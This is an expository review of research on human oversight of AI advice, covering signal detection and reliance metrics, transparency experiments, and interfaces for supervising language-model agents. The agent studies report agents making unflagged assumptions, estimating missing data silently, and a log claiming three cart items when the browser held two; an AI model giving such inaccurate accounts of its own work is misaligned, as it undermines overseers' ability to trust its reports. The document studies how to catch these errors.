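Signal detection theory separates how well people tell right outputs from wrong ones from how readily they accept any output. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to human oversight of AI. Let *H* be the share of right outputs that people accept and *F* the share of wrong outputs that they accept. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and higher shares become positive numbers. Then:

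sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A sensitivity of 0 means people accept wrong outputs as often as right ones. A negative criterion means they lean towards accepting outputs, and a positive one means they lean towards rejecting them.

| | *H* | *F* | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display A | 95% | 60% | 1.64 − 0.25 = 1.39 | −0.95 |
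| Display B | 85% | 20% | 1.04 + 0.84 = 1.88 | −0.10 |

People with B are better at telling right plans from wrong ones, while people with A lean strongly towards accepting.

Leaning is not a fault in itself. As *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains, the criterion depends on the costs and benefits of each outcome. It should also depend on how often the AI is right. In the standard model, the best criterion is:

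*c* = ln[(share wrong ÷ share right) × (cost of accepting a wrong output ÷ cost of rejecting a right one)] ÷ *d′*

With equal costs and an AI that is right 80% of the time, this gives −1.00 for A and −0.74 for B. People using A are already close to their best and can't do much better than 84 correct decisions. People using B accept too little, and could reach about 88 if they accepted more readily. If people adjusted their criterion to the costs, B would do at least as well as A whatever the costs were. A therefore does better in the platform example only because B's users are too cautious for that task. Training might correct that, but it is less likely to make up for information that display A does not give.

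Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a real case where similar accuracy hid a shift in the criterion. They asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the display designs, but people who received a recommendation needed less evidence to report a theme than people without AI. A design that let people explore the evidence without a recommendation caused no significant shift, but each decision took 48.5 seconds, compared with 28.9 for the plain recommendation. The criterion here describes people's answers about the theme, not their acceptance of the AI's advice, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for A and B.

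The formulas assume that the evidence people see follows a bell curve, with the same spread for right and wrong outputs. They also need enough wrong cases, because if someone rejects every wrong output, *F* is zero and the sensitivity is infinite. One remedy, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), is to add 0.5 to the number of outputs accepted and 1 to the total. For someone who rejects every wrong output, the corrected *F* is 8% with 5 wrong cases and 2% with 20, so the calculated sensitivity still depends on the number of wrong cases.

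### Using the person's own first judgement

People may accept a right output because the AI persuaded them or because they already thought the same. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish these cases by asking people to decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards. They then calculate two shares:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
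- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose the dispatchers' first judgements matched the AI's in 60 of the 80 cases where it was right and 2 of the 20 where it was wrong, and that they never changed a judgement that matched. That leaves 20 disagreements where the AI was right and 18 where it was wrong. With display A, dispatchers switched to the AI's answer in 16 of the 20, a relative AI reliance of 80%, and kept their own in 8 of the 18, a relative self-reliance of 44%. With display B, they switched in 8 of the 20 (40%) and kept their own answer in 16 of the 18 (89%). Dispatchers accepted 76 of the AI's right plans with A and 68 with B, but 60 of the plans in each total don't help measure the AI's influence, because dispatchers had chosen them before seeing its answer.

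Schemmer and colleagues tested the measure with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Everyone saw the AI's verdict, and half also saw which words had influenced it. These explanations raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, at the edge of statistical significance, while relative self-reliance changed little, from 72% to 69%. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not simply make people rely on the AI more often, because that would have lowered self-reliance significantly.

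The numbers don't fully support this conclusion. Without explanations, people switched to right advice 30% of the time and to wrong advice 28% of the time, so they could hardly tell right advice from wrong. The high self-reliance mostly shows that they rarely changed their minds. With explanations, the figures were 39% and 31%, but the test used in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* would be needed to show that the gap had really widened. The researchers also chose the 16 reviews so that the AI, which was usually 86% accurate, was right on exactly half of them, which is no better than random guessing on a two-way choice.

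People often seem reluctant to switch to an AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found across ten datasets that when advice contradicted people, they adopted it in 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own judgement in 80% of the cases where they were right.

The method assumes that asking for a first judgement does not change how people treat the advice. That is doubtful for a dispatcher who normally reads the AI's plan without first making their own, since making a plan may reveal the closure. The two shares also leave out cases where the person and the AI agree on the wrong answer. These may be the most dangerous, because nothing prompts the person to look again.

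### Accepting too often, or in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue against judging each acceptance of AI advice by its outcome. A person who accepts advice that is 95% likely to be right has decided well, even if the advice turns out to be wrong. Their framework compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, like the ideal user in value-of-information calculations. It also weighs mistakes by their effect on expected payoff, so a mistake counts for little when the person and the AI were about equally likely to be right.

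One way to measure reliance starts with a person's reliance level, the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. The researcher then divides the person's shortfall from the ideal into reliance loss, which comes from choosing the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from choosing it in the wrong cases. To separate the two, the researcher calculates how well an ideal decision-maker would do if it had to choose the AI exactly as often as the person did.

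In the dispatchers' case, suppose for simplicity that the information is enough to settle every disagreement. The ideal decision-maker would then get 98 cases right, missing only the two where the dispatcher and the AI made the same mistake. Always following the AI would get 80 right, and always following the dispatcher's first judgement would get 78, so choosing well between them can add at most 18 correct cases to what the AI achieves alone.

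| Correct decisions | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal decision-maker | 98 | 98 |
| Ideal, but choosing the AI as often as people did | 92 | 88 |
| People | 84 | 84 |
| Reliance loss | 6 of 18 (33%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Discrimination loss | 8 of 18 (44%) | 4 of 18 (22%) |

People using A sided with the AI in 26 of the 38 disagreements, and people using B did so in 10. The ideal is 20. B's users would gain most from accepting the AI's plans more often, while A's users would gain most from better ways to tell which plans are wrong. These conclusions agree with the signal detection results.

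Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had led to over-reliance. People did choose the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this only slightly reduced their performance. Nearly all the loss came from choosing the AI on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would have helped little. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, always following the AI would have produced better results than people achieved in any group, so researchers can learn little from a study like that about how to combine human and AI judgment.

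The framework assumes that people form their own judgement and also consult the AI, and that the researcher knows that initial judgement and the payoffs. The hardest part is calculating what the ideal decision-maker could achieve. If every case is unique, like the text of a review, the researcher can only estimate an upper and a lower limit. The upper limit, such as the 98 in the table, assumes the decision-maker already knows the outcomes in the data. If display A never showed track closures, part of its discrimination loss would come from that missing information, and even a perfect user couldn't avoid it.

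### Srivastava and colleagues' experiment

*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) raises the same measurement questions. It tested one of the simplest kinds of transparency, showing people the information that the AI uses. Participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to execute or abort the path that an "AI Mission Computer" proposed for landing a probe. Everyone saw six charts describing the path, such as its heating and acceleration. One group saw no information about the conditions behind the path, which were satellite positions, dust storms and the angle of entry. A second group saw this information, and a third saw it and answered questions about it. Half of each group only viewed the six charts, while the other half had to rate each one.

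*Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2022) describes an experiment with two phases, each with 90 participants recruited online. In the first phase, the researchers put 15 people in each of the six combinations and required them to pass a set standard in training. Everyone then judged ten landings. They made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. The AI was always right in the first phase and right 60% of the time in the second, when it failed in particular weather. The researchers did not tell participants this.

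With the reliable AI, people without information about conditions made the same first decision as the AI 60–85% of the time, compared with 80–95% for people who had the information. After everyone had seen the recommendation, final agreement was about 90% in all groups. People without the information had switched to the AI's answer more often, which the 2022 slides label over-reliance. But the AI was always right in this phase, so each switch corrected a mistake. The phase cannot show over-reliance because people had no wrong recommendations to accept.

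In the second phase, people with more information about conditions accepted the AI's recommendation significantly less often when it was wrong, with acceptance falling towards 40%. When it was right, acceptance rose towards 100%, although final agreement across all cases did not differ significantly. Rating the charts had no significant effect on either.

Participants who saw the conditions reported more effort and mental demand in both phases. Their ratings of the AI's capabilities did not differ significantly from other participants', so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the main benefit.

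The measure of shared SA, a common understanding of the facts that both the person and the AI need, is weaker. Srivastava and colleagues measured how often the person's first decision matched the AI's, and treated 60% as the ideal in the second phase. A participant could reach 60% by agreeing with all six right recommendations and none of the four wrong ones, but also by agreeing with four right ones and two wrong ones. The rate of agreement did not differ significantly between groups in that phase. The researchers acknowledge that they could not directly measure the SA of people who saw no information about conditions.

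The AI also told the groups that saw the conditions whether those conditions were risky, and it was always correct about this, even in the second phase. Some of the improvement may have come from this verdict rather than from seeing the conditions. The participants were also novices, and the researchers had designed the AI's errors to be detectable. Still, over-reliance fell enough to make the approach worth testing with experienced operators.

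### Rare failures

Experiments include far more AI failures than most people will meet at work. If the dispatcher's AI were wrong once in 100 plans, a researcher would need about 2,000 plans to observe 20 errors. Making the AI fail more often reduces the number of plans needed, but it may put people on guard. By the formula for the best criterion, people should also accept output much more readily from an AI that is right 99% of the time than from one that is right 80% of the time. Acceptance rates from a test with many errors therefore don't predict how many errors people will catch at work.

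Another design gives each person a long run of correct plans and then a single wrong one. One wrong plan per person is too few to calculate an individual's sensitivity, so this design measures only the group. If 8 of 40 dispatchers accept the wrong plan, the true rate is plausibly between about 10% and 35%. That is precise enough to distinguish a display like A, where people accept 60% of wrong plans, from one like B, where they accept 20%. The researcher can use only the first failure, because people who have seen one will be looking for the next.

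The cases the AI gets wrong should also vary in difficulty. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes two opposite effects of a harder task. People may rely on the automation more because they doubt themselves, or less because they notice its errors. If the AI fails only on hard cases, a researcher can't tell whether people are reacting to the error or to the difficulty.

### Practice

Reliance changes as people gain experience, but Raees and Papangelis found that most studies measure it only in one-off encounters. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people completed ten puzzles with feedback and ten without. Everyone became better at detecting themes, but people who received recommendations, with or without explanations, also came to need less evidence, while people without AI did not. A test that ended after the first ten puzzles would have missed part of that shift.

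A display can also work by helping people learn. An experiment with 100 people in *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues, 2023) identified human learning as a key link to appropriate reliance, according to *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025). Researchers comparing two displays should therefore give each display to different people or vary the order, and should report early and late cases separately. Otherwise the second display may look better only because people have had more practice.

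### Checking behaviour

Two dispatchers may both accept a correct plan, one after comparing it with the closure log and the other without looking. Both cases fall in the same cell of the four-outcome table, but only the first dispatcher would have caught a conflict with a closed track. Recording what people check provides evidence from every case, including the many in which the AI is right, so it is especially useful when failures are rare. In a study of automated driving, *How Can I Trust You?* counts reduced monitoring of the driving task as a form of reliance. Eye tracking is another way to measure reliance.

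In the earlier warning-flag example, dispatchers did best by checking only the flagged plans, so more checking is not always better. A researcher does not have to wait for a failure to measure how closely dispatchers follow that pattern.

However, the software doesn't record every check. A dispatcher may phone the inspector, for example. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) makes a similar point about chatbot conversations, which show what users say next but mostly not what they believe or later decide.

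People may also check an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion, according to evidence cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026). A test should therefore include some wrong plans that look right to an experienced dispatcher at first glance, such as one that follows the usual overtaking route when that track has just closed.

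## What experiments found when displays showed more

In dozens of experiments, researchers have given some people more information than others about what an automated agent was doing and why. People who saw more usually made better use of the agent's advice, and their mental workload rarely rose. But they improved mostly at accepting correct advice, and much less reliably at rejecting wrong advice. In some experiments they did not improve at all.

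### Judging an agent's proposals

In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016), participants had to choose the best of an agent's plans for defending a military base with unmanned land, air and sea vehicles. The researchers added information in the order of the SAT model, starting with the basic plan, then the agent's reasoning, then its projections and uncertainty. According to the National Academies' *AI Transparency and Explainability* (2022), adding the reasoning raised correct use of the agent by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding the projections and uncertainty raised correct use by 2% and correct rejection by 14%. Trust ratings also rose, but perceived workload did not.

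The last layer seems to have helped people see when to doubt the agent. Its uncertainty messages described conditions the plan depended on, such as how far fog would slow a vehicle. A participant who read one could ask whether the plan needed that vehicle to arrive quickly. But the layer also contained projections, so the 14% can't be credited to uncertainty alone. Stowers and colleagues later added uncertainty as a separate step and found that it improved performance.

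Researchers at the University of Western Australia have run a series of similar experiments in which people choose between two uninhabited vehicles with advice from an automated aid. People tend to reject too much advice from an aid that is often wrong and accept too much from one that is seldom wrong. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested whether a more transparent display would reduce both errors.

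The 193 participants each completed 120 missions. The aid was reliable on 65% of missions for half of them and on 90% for the rest. Everyone saw the aid's final scores for each vehicle. Half also saw how the aid reached those scores, including which conditions it took into account, such as thunderstorms, and how much each added or subtracted. Participants chose a vehicle and said whether the aid's information was accurate. An acceptance counted as correct only if both answers were right.

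By that measure, people correctly accepted right advice on 94% of missions with the fuller display and 88% with the plainer one. The fuller display helped most with the less reliable aid. People using it also decided faster, in 13.5 seconds instead of 18.0, and rated their workload slightly lower, at 53.0 out of 100 instead of 57.6. The gain in acceptance is hard to interpret under this strict measure because the fuller display made it easier to see whether the information was accurate. Some of the gain may come from better answers to that question rather than better choices of vehicle.

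The fuller display did not significantly improve people's rejection of wrong advice. With the more reliable aid, people rejected 65% of wrong recommendations when they had the fuller display and 67% when they had the plainer one. With the less reliable aid and the fuller display, they rejected 76%. Yet the fuller display often showed the error, for example by leaving out the symbol of a storm that the aid had ignored. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that people with the more reliable aid examined this information less closely, which is a small-scale example of the automation conundrum. The evidence is limited because the more reliable aid gave each person at most 12 wrong recommendations, and the overall test for an interaction between transparency and reliability was not significant.

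The 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, with 131 students and an aid that was right 75% of the time, had a similar result. When the display showed more, the students became better at telling right advice from wrong, but only because they accepted more of the right advice. They did not reject more of the wrong advice, and they became more biased towards agreeing with the aid. The same paper cites a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency made participants reject wrong advice less often.

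In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) measured how often people checked an aid's advice with a calculator when checking cost them money. The researchers also varied the financial risk of each decision. When the risk was high, people checked more often, rejected more wrong advice and reported a higher workload. With a more transparent display, people checked less and did not spend extra time on high-risk decisions, but their decisions were no more accurate and their workload did not change.

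Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit, which it is if the display already shows what the check would have revealed. But suppose a dispatcher stops consulting the closure log because the planner's reasons are so clear. If the planner never received a closure, its reasons won't include it, and the dispatcher has skipped the only check that would have caught the error.

### Three experiments in a nuclear control room

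Most of these participants were students. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) instead tested licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator.

The first two experiments concerned automation that works on individual components, such as controllers and protective interlocks. In the transparent version, operators could see automatic activity beside the components on their usual displays. They also had dedicated screens for following controllers and programs in detail, and the system reported what the automation was doing. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of the field, reports that operators using this version responded faster to disturbances, detected more deviations in the process, achieved more of their goals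 and found the task less complex.

Participants' self-rated situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, when spoken messages said what had failed and why. Messages that said only what had failed made no difference. The ratings were made with SART, so the improvement may reflect greater confidence more than greater awareness.

In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures, including starting the plant from cold. Two additional displays showed which step it was on, what it had done, what it would do next and any alerts. Operators with these displays did not differ from those without them in situation awareness, workload or achievement of goals, but they detected fewer deviations in the process and verified less of the system's information.

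Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators could not follow the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. That may be right, but this experiment differed from the first two in several ways, including what the automation controlled, what the operators had to do and where the information appeared. The earlier experiments had also used some dedicated screens, so a separate screen cannot be the whole explanation. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude only that designers should be cautious about extending the principle from components to agents. The dispatcher's planner is closer to the third kind of automation, so a window listing everything it has done could make the dispatcher worse at noticing trouble on the railway.

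### Why the reviews disagree

Van de Merwe and colleagues screened 1,575 papers and found 17 experimental studies from safety-critical fields that met their criteria. Twelve used participants who were not experts in the task, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Nine measured SA, and only five measured SA, workload and performance together. The review groups the studies by what people had to do:

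| What participants did | Studies | Usual result of showing more |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the agent's proposals | 6 | Better decisions about proposals and no rise in workload; response times varied; only one study measured SA |
| Supervised the agent and stepped in | 5 | Moderate gains in SA, workload and performance, but not with plant-wide nuclear automation or in a study of a robot navigating a track |
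| Only watched | 6 | No clear pattern, and little evidence on performance |

Workload rose in only two of the 17 studies. In one, people looked at the display for longer. In the other, the increase was mainly in ratings of physical demand, which the researchers attributed to having more text to read.

A second review, a meta-analysis by Sargent, Walter and Wickens (2023), is more favourable. It combines effect sizes statistically instead of describing each study. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that the meta-analysis found a large benefit of transparency for accuracy, a medium one for speed, and an improvement in SA. Transparency also made people depend more on the automation, which risks over-reliance when the automation is wrong.

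Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, reached the conclusion least favourable to transparency. She found 46 eligible experiments and combined ten in an analysis of task performance, but could not conclude from these that transparency improves performance on average. She saw little evidence that designers can apply it as a general principle.

The three reviews differ in what they included and how they combined it:

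| | Studies | Outcomes | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van de Merwe and colleagues | 17, published up to January 2021 | SA, workload and performance | Described which results improved, worsened or stayed the same |
| Sargent and colleagues | 81, by Rajabiyazdi's count | Accuracy, speed, dependence and SA, among others | Combined effect sizes |
| Rajabiyazdi | 10 of 46 eligible | Task performance | Combined effect sizes for comparisons in which one type of information was added |

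The type of comparison probably explains part of the disagreement, because adding one kind of information should usually help less than adding several at once. Sargent and colleagues also covered different forms of transparency, including raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about the algorithm, so their average is a poor guide to the effect of any one form. The first review may make transparency look less useful than it is by describing results as "no effect", since a small study can easily miss a real effect.

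Reviewers can also ask about the average effect or about the effect in the next system that somebody builds. Suppose that ten studies give an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.15, and that the true effect varies between systems with a standard deviation of 0.35. (These figures are invented.) The 95% interval for the average is:

0.40 ± 1.96 × 0.15, or 0.11 to 0.69

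The interval for a new system also has to include the variation between systems. With ten studies, the usual formula gives:

0.40 ± 2.31 × √(0.15² + 0.35²), or −0.48 to 1.28

In this example, transparency helps on average, but a new transparent display could still make people perform worse. Designers therefore need the second interval, which most summaries of the field don't give. Rajabiyazdi considered it as a way to judge what transparency would do in a new system.

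Ten varied studies may be too few to detect a moderate average benefit, so her result does not show that transparency has no effect. She also reports that many experimenters left out figures she needed or published them selectively, and that she had not yet assessed publication bias. If journals are less likely to publish studies in which transparency had no effect, all three reviews will overstate its benefit. The favourable averages justify trying a more transparent display, but not adopting one without a test.

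### What the successful displays have in common

Gains are most consistent where people have to judge a proposal or step in. This makes sense, because information can improve performance only if people have something to decide. But van de Merwe and colleagues chose this grouping after collecting the studies, and they note that the data could be organised in other ways. The studies of passive watching also rarely measured performance, so most could not have found an improvement. We can learn little from them about whether showing more helps someone who watches for hours and then suddenly has to act.

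The position and form of the information may matter too. The component-level displays in the nuclear plant put much of it where operators were already looking. Gegoff and colleagues attribute their shorter decision times partly to using symbols and graphs, since earlier studies that displayed text had often found no reduction. The nuclear experiments did not isolate the effect of position, which would require comparing the same information in the main display and in a separate window.

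Confidence ratings may have done so little because, on their own, they gave people no reason to change their decisions. In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the aid was right 90% of the time when it was "highly confident" and 60% of the time when it was "somewhat confident". There were only two vehicles to choose from, so advice that was 60% likely to be right was still better than the alternative. A person who knew nothing else should have accepted the advice every time, so the rating had no value by itself. People could still have used it to decide when to look more closely, but they mostly just accepted less advice when confidence was lower. They rejected more of both the wrong and the right advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

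*Transparent systems, opaque results* tested an aid that told people which way to turn a simulated ship. The aid's confidence ratings had the same limitation and no significant effect. Even on the hardest problems, the aid was right 59% of the time.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots an aid for handling ice on an aircraft in flight. As Tatasciore and colleagues explain, the aid's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so knowing its confidence could change which decision was best. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Some of them rejected all low-confidence advice, which was sensible but meant also rejecting the quarter that was right.

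Designers can also give people useful information before the task instead of on the screen during it. In another experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, 72 students learned beforehand that the ship's aid accounted for the collision regulations. When it correctly advised a left turn, against the usual rule of turning right, they complied 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier study. They also followed its wrong advice less often, 68% of the time compared with 85%. This fits Miller's argument for explaining an AI before the work starts. But the aid in the earlier study did not account for the regulations, so the improvement may come from the new aid, the new instructions or both.

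### Which item helped?

All 17 studies in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues compared displays that showed less information with displays that showed more. Such comparisons can show that a fuller display works better, but usually not which part of it made the difference. Suppose one version of the dispatcher's display shows the AI's plan, a second adds the AI's reasons, and a third also lists the closures the AI allowed for and the expected delays. If dispatchers catch more wrong plans with the third version, the list of closures may account for the whole improvement. The designer can't tell whether the list would have worked without the reasons, or whether the delays only added clutter.

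Testing every combination of three added items takes eight displays, and six items would take 64. Comparing the full display with versions that each leave out one item takes only four displays for three items, and shows what each item adds to the others. This method can miss the effect of two items that serve the same purpose, because removing either one changes nothing while the other remains.

*Deciphering Automation Transparency (2025)* tested the effects of additional information and recommendations separately, whereas earlier experiments had usually combined them. Participants saw no, medium or high amounts of additional information when choosing uninhabited vehicles, and each person worked both with and without a recommendation. More information led to faster decisions and lower workload, but it significantly improved the choice of vehicle only when people also received a recommendation.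 However, recommendations made people worse at telling whether the system's information was accurate, apparently because they examined it less closely.

These results suggest that dispatchers who receive a plan may choose better on most days but be less likely to notice when the AI is working from bad data. The display could compensate by stating the most important conflict directly, as in "plan uses closed track 2", so that dispatchers can notice it without reading the rest closely.

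Adding detail does not seem to offset the accuracy people lose under time pressure or when doing a second task. Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) report that transparency had not done so in earlier experiments, and their two new experiments also showed no significant gain in accuracy. But when the researchers combined the data from their vehicle experiments to date, higher transparency improved accuracy and trust and reduced decision time and workload. The combined result is more precise than that of any single experiment, but it comes from one research group using variants of one task.

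Telling people to be careful may not help much. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, some participants received a message whenever their trust seemed inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display. These messages did not improve how well participants used the advice, but a more transparent display did.

### From scripted agents to current AI

In most of these experiments the agent was simulated, and the researchers decided in advance when it would be wrong. This gave them control over the errors but also made the display unusually trustworthy. In the Australian vehicle task, the graph accurately showed what the aid had considered, so a missing storm symbol always meant the aid had missed the storm. An AI that learned from data may give an explanation that doesn't match how it reached its output. A dispatcher who checked such an explanation could find nothing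 wrong with it and accept a bad plan with more confidence.

Participants also had better preparation and feedback than most users get. Gegoff and colleagues told them what kinds of error the aid could make, gave them 20 practice missions without it, and told them after every mission whether its advice had been right. At work, a dispatcher may learn hours later that a plan was poor, or never find out, and the next update to the aid may introduce new kinds of error.

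Experiments with real machine learning are less encouraging than those with scripted agents. Rajabiyazdi trained a model to predict when parts of a hydraulic system needed replacing. She asked 24 chemical engineering students to judge the condition of the parts with its help, and showed them the weight of each input, the model's decision rules, or both. She found no evidence that showing the model's rationale improved their reliance, trust, workload or performance. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. A standard explanation also did not help in Guo and colleagues' much larger house-price experiment, but highlighting what people had probably missed did help.

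In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) recorded participants' brain activity as they watched what they believed was a machine learning model doing a simple letter task. Some participants had learned beforehand about a bias in the model's performance. This affected neither their trust ratings nor their brain responses, and Stites and colleagues conclude that trust develops mainly from seeing how a model performs. The model was simulated and participants had no decision to make, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who work with an AI.

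The effect of reliability probably carries over better, because it depends more on people than on how the agent works. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, the fuller display helped most with the less reliable aid. If that holds generally, the same display will help less with an AI that is wrong once in 100 times than it did in experiments where the agent was wrong a quarter or a third of the time.

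The most direct test of a display uses the AI's own mistakes. A railway could save its AI planner's wrong plans, with the reasons the planner gave at the time, and replay them in a simulator among many correct ones. Dispatchers would then face the AI's real errors and explanations, including wrong plans whose stated reasons sound good.

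## Displays for supervising language-model agents

A language-model agent plans a task and carries it out step by step, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Its user follows the work through a trace, an on-screen record of the agent's plans, reasoning and actions. Some features of this work are new, but the display's designer has the same problem as the designer of the dispatcher's screen, because a trace can hold far more than anyone will read.

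### How supervising an agent differs

Runs are often long, and their length is hard to predict. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. One said that a run might end "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten of the 12 often watched the trace for mistakes, although this tended to feel like wasted time. Eleven had switched to other work, which could keep them away longer than they intended. Someone who returns to an agent has to reconstruct what happened, unlike a dispatcher on duty, who has seen most of the last twenty minutes' events.

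People also run several agents at once. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers who use coding agents in parallel, most often three at a time. The signals these developers most reliably missed were the agents' questions and errors, which needed an immediate response. The developers could not have read everything that even one agent wrote. The paper cites measurements in which coding agents wrote 34 to 47 tokens (short pieces of words) per second, while an average adult reads about 5.

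Many of the tasks are open-ended. A request for a good restaurant has many acceptable answers, and the user may decide what matters only after seeing a few, whereas the dispatcher's plan either uses a closed track or doesn't.

Much of the trace is also text the agent writes about itself. If the agent writes that it checked the official price, that statement may be wrong, like any other model output.

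### What current interfaces show

Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that uses a browser, has most of the usual elements. The agent first proposes a plan, which the user can edit. As it works, the user sees a line of text for each action, a summary of each group of actions and a live view of the browser. The interface saves screenshots and links them to the actions. It asks for approval before any step the agent could not reverse, and it ends with an answer and a summary of the process.

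Together these elements show much about the agent's state, plans and reasons, but less about its limits or what it looked for and didn't find. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe a separate problem with approval requests, approval fatigue, in which people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

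### Errors that people missed

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants gave the agent three tasks to work on at once. They could edit its plans, take over the browser or try again. The researchers then checked whether the person and the agent had together completed each task correctly.

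One task was to calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. The agent also assumed the family did not live in Washington state. Only two participants noticed that, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

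Five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes also went wrong, as did one of nine attempts to order a pizza. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two items.

The study didn't compare the trace with another display, so it can't show that the trace alone caused the ten wrong answers. A better agent would have found the youth price. But participants described the trace as long and repetitive, and the pizza case shows that someone can miss an error plainly visible in the next panel.

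### Three ways to summarise a run

In the second study, participants used three new designs alongside the full trace to judge answers from finished runs. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes in order. The citation design gave a short justification of the answer with links to screenshots. The specification listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each requirement met. For the aquarium, an assumption might be that the family lives outside the state, and a requirement might be that the total covers four visits.

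| Design | Accuracy when the agent was wrong | Accuracy when it was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart encourages this reasoning because it shows whether the agent opened the right page but not whether it read the right figure there. The specification directs attention to what the answer needs, and one participant ranked it first because it showed what the agent could not find.

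The comparison between designs is rough because each had its own three tasks, and the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to spot. The difference between 39% and 65% is also only six judgements out of 23. People took longest with the specification and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some could not relate the checklist to what the agent had done.

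### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification to the trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the relevant text and highlighted part of a screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could also use the web and had about five minutes per answer.

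The paper reports percentages and averages, from which the counts in this table follow:

| | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

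Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which is two more correct judgements out of 48. Both gains came from accepting right answers, so over-reliance did not fall.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the standard trace, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, and that doubt could have led them to check the answer again. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both cases.

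The paper expresses these differences as Hedges' *g*, a measure of effect size that allows comparison between quantities in different units:

*g* = *J* × (difference between the two averages ÷ standard deviation)

People caught errors 41 seconds faster with the new interface, and their times had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives −0.67, and multiplying by *J*, a correction for small samples (0.97 here), gives −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The effect was 0.18 on accuracy and 0.85 on confidence in missed errors.

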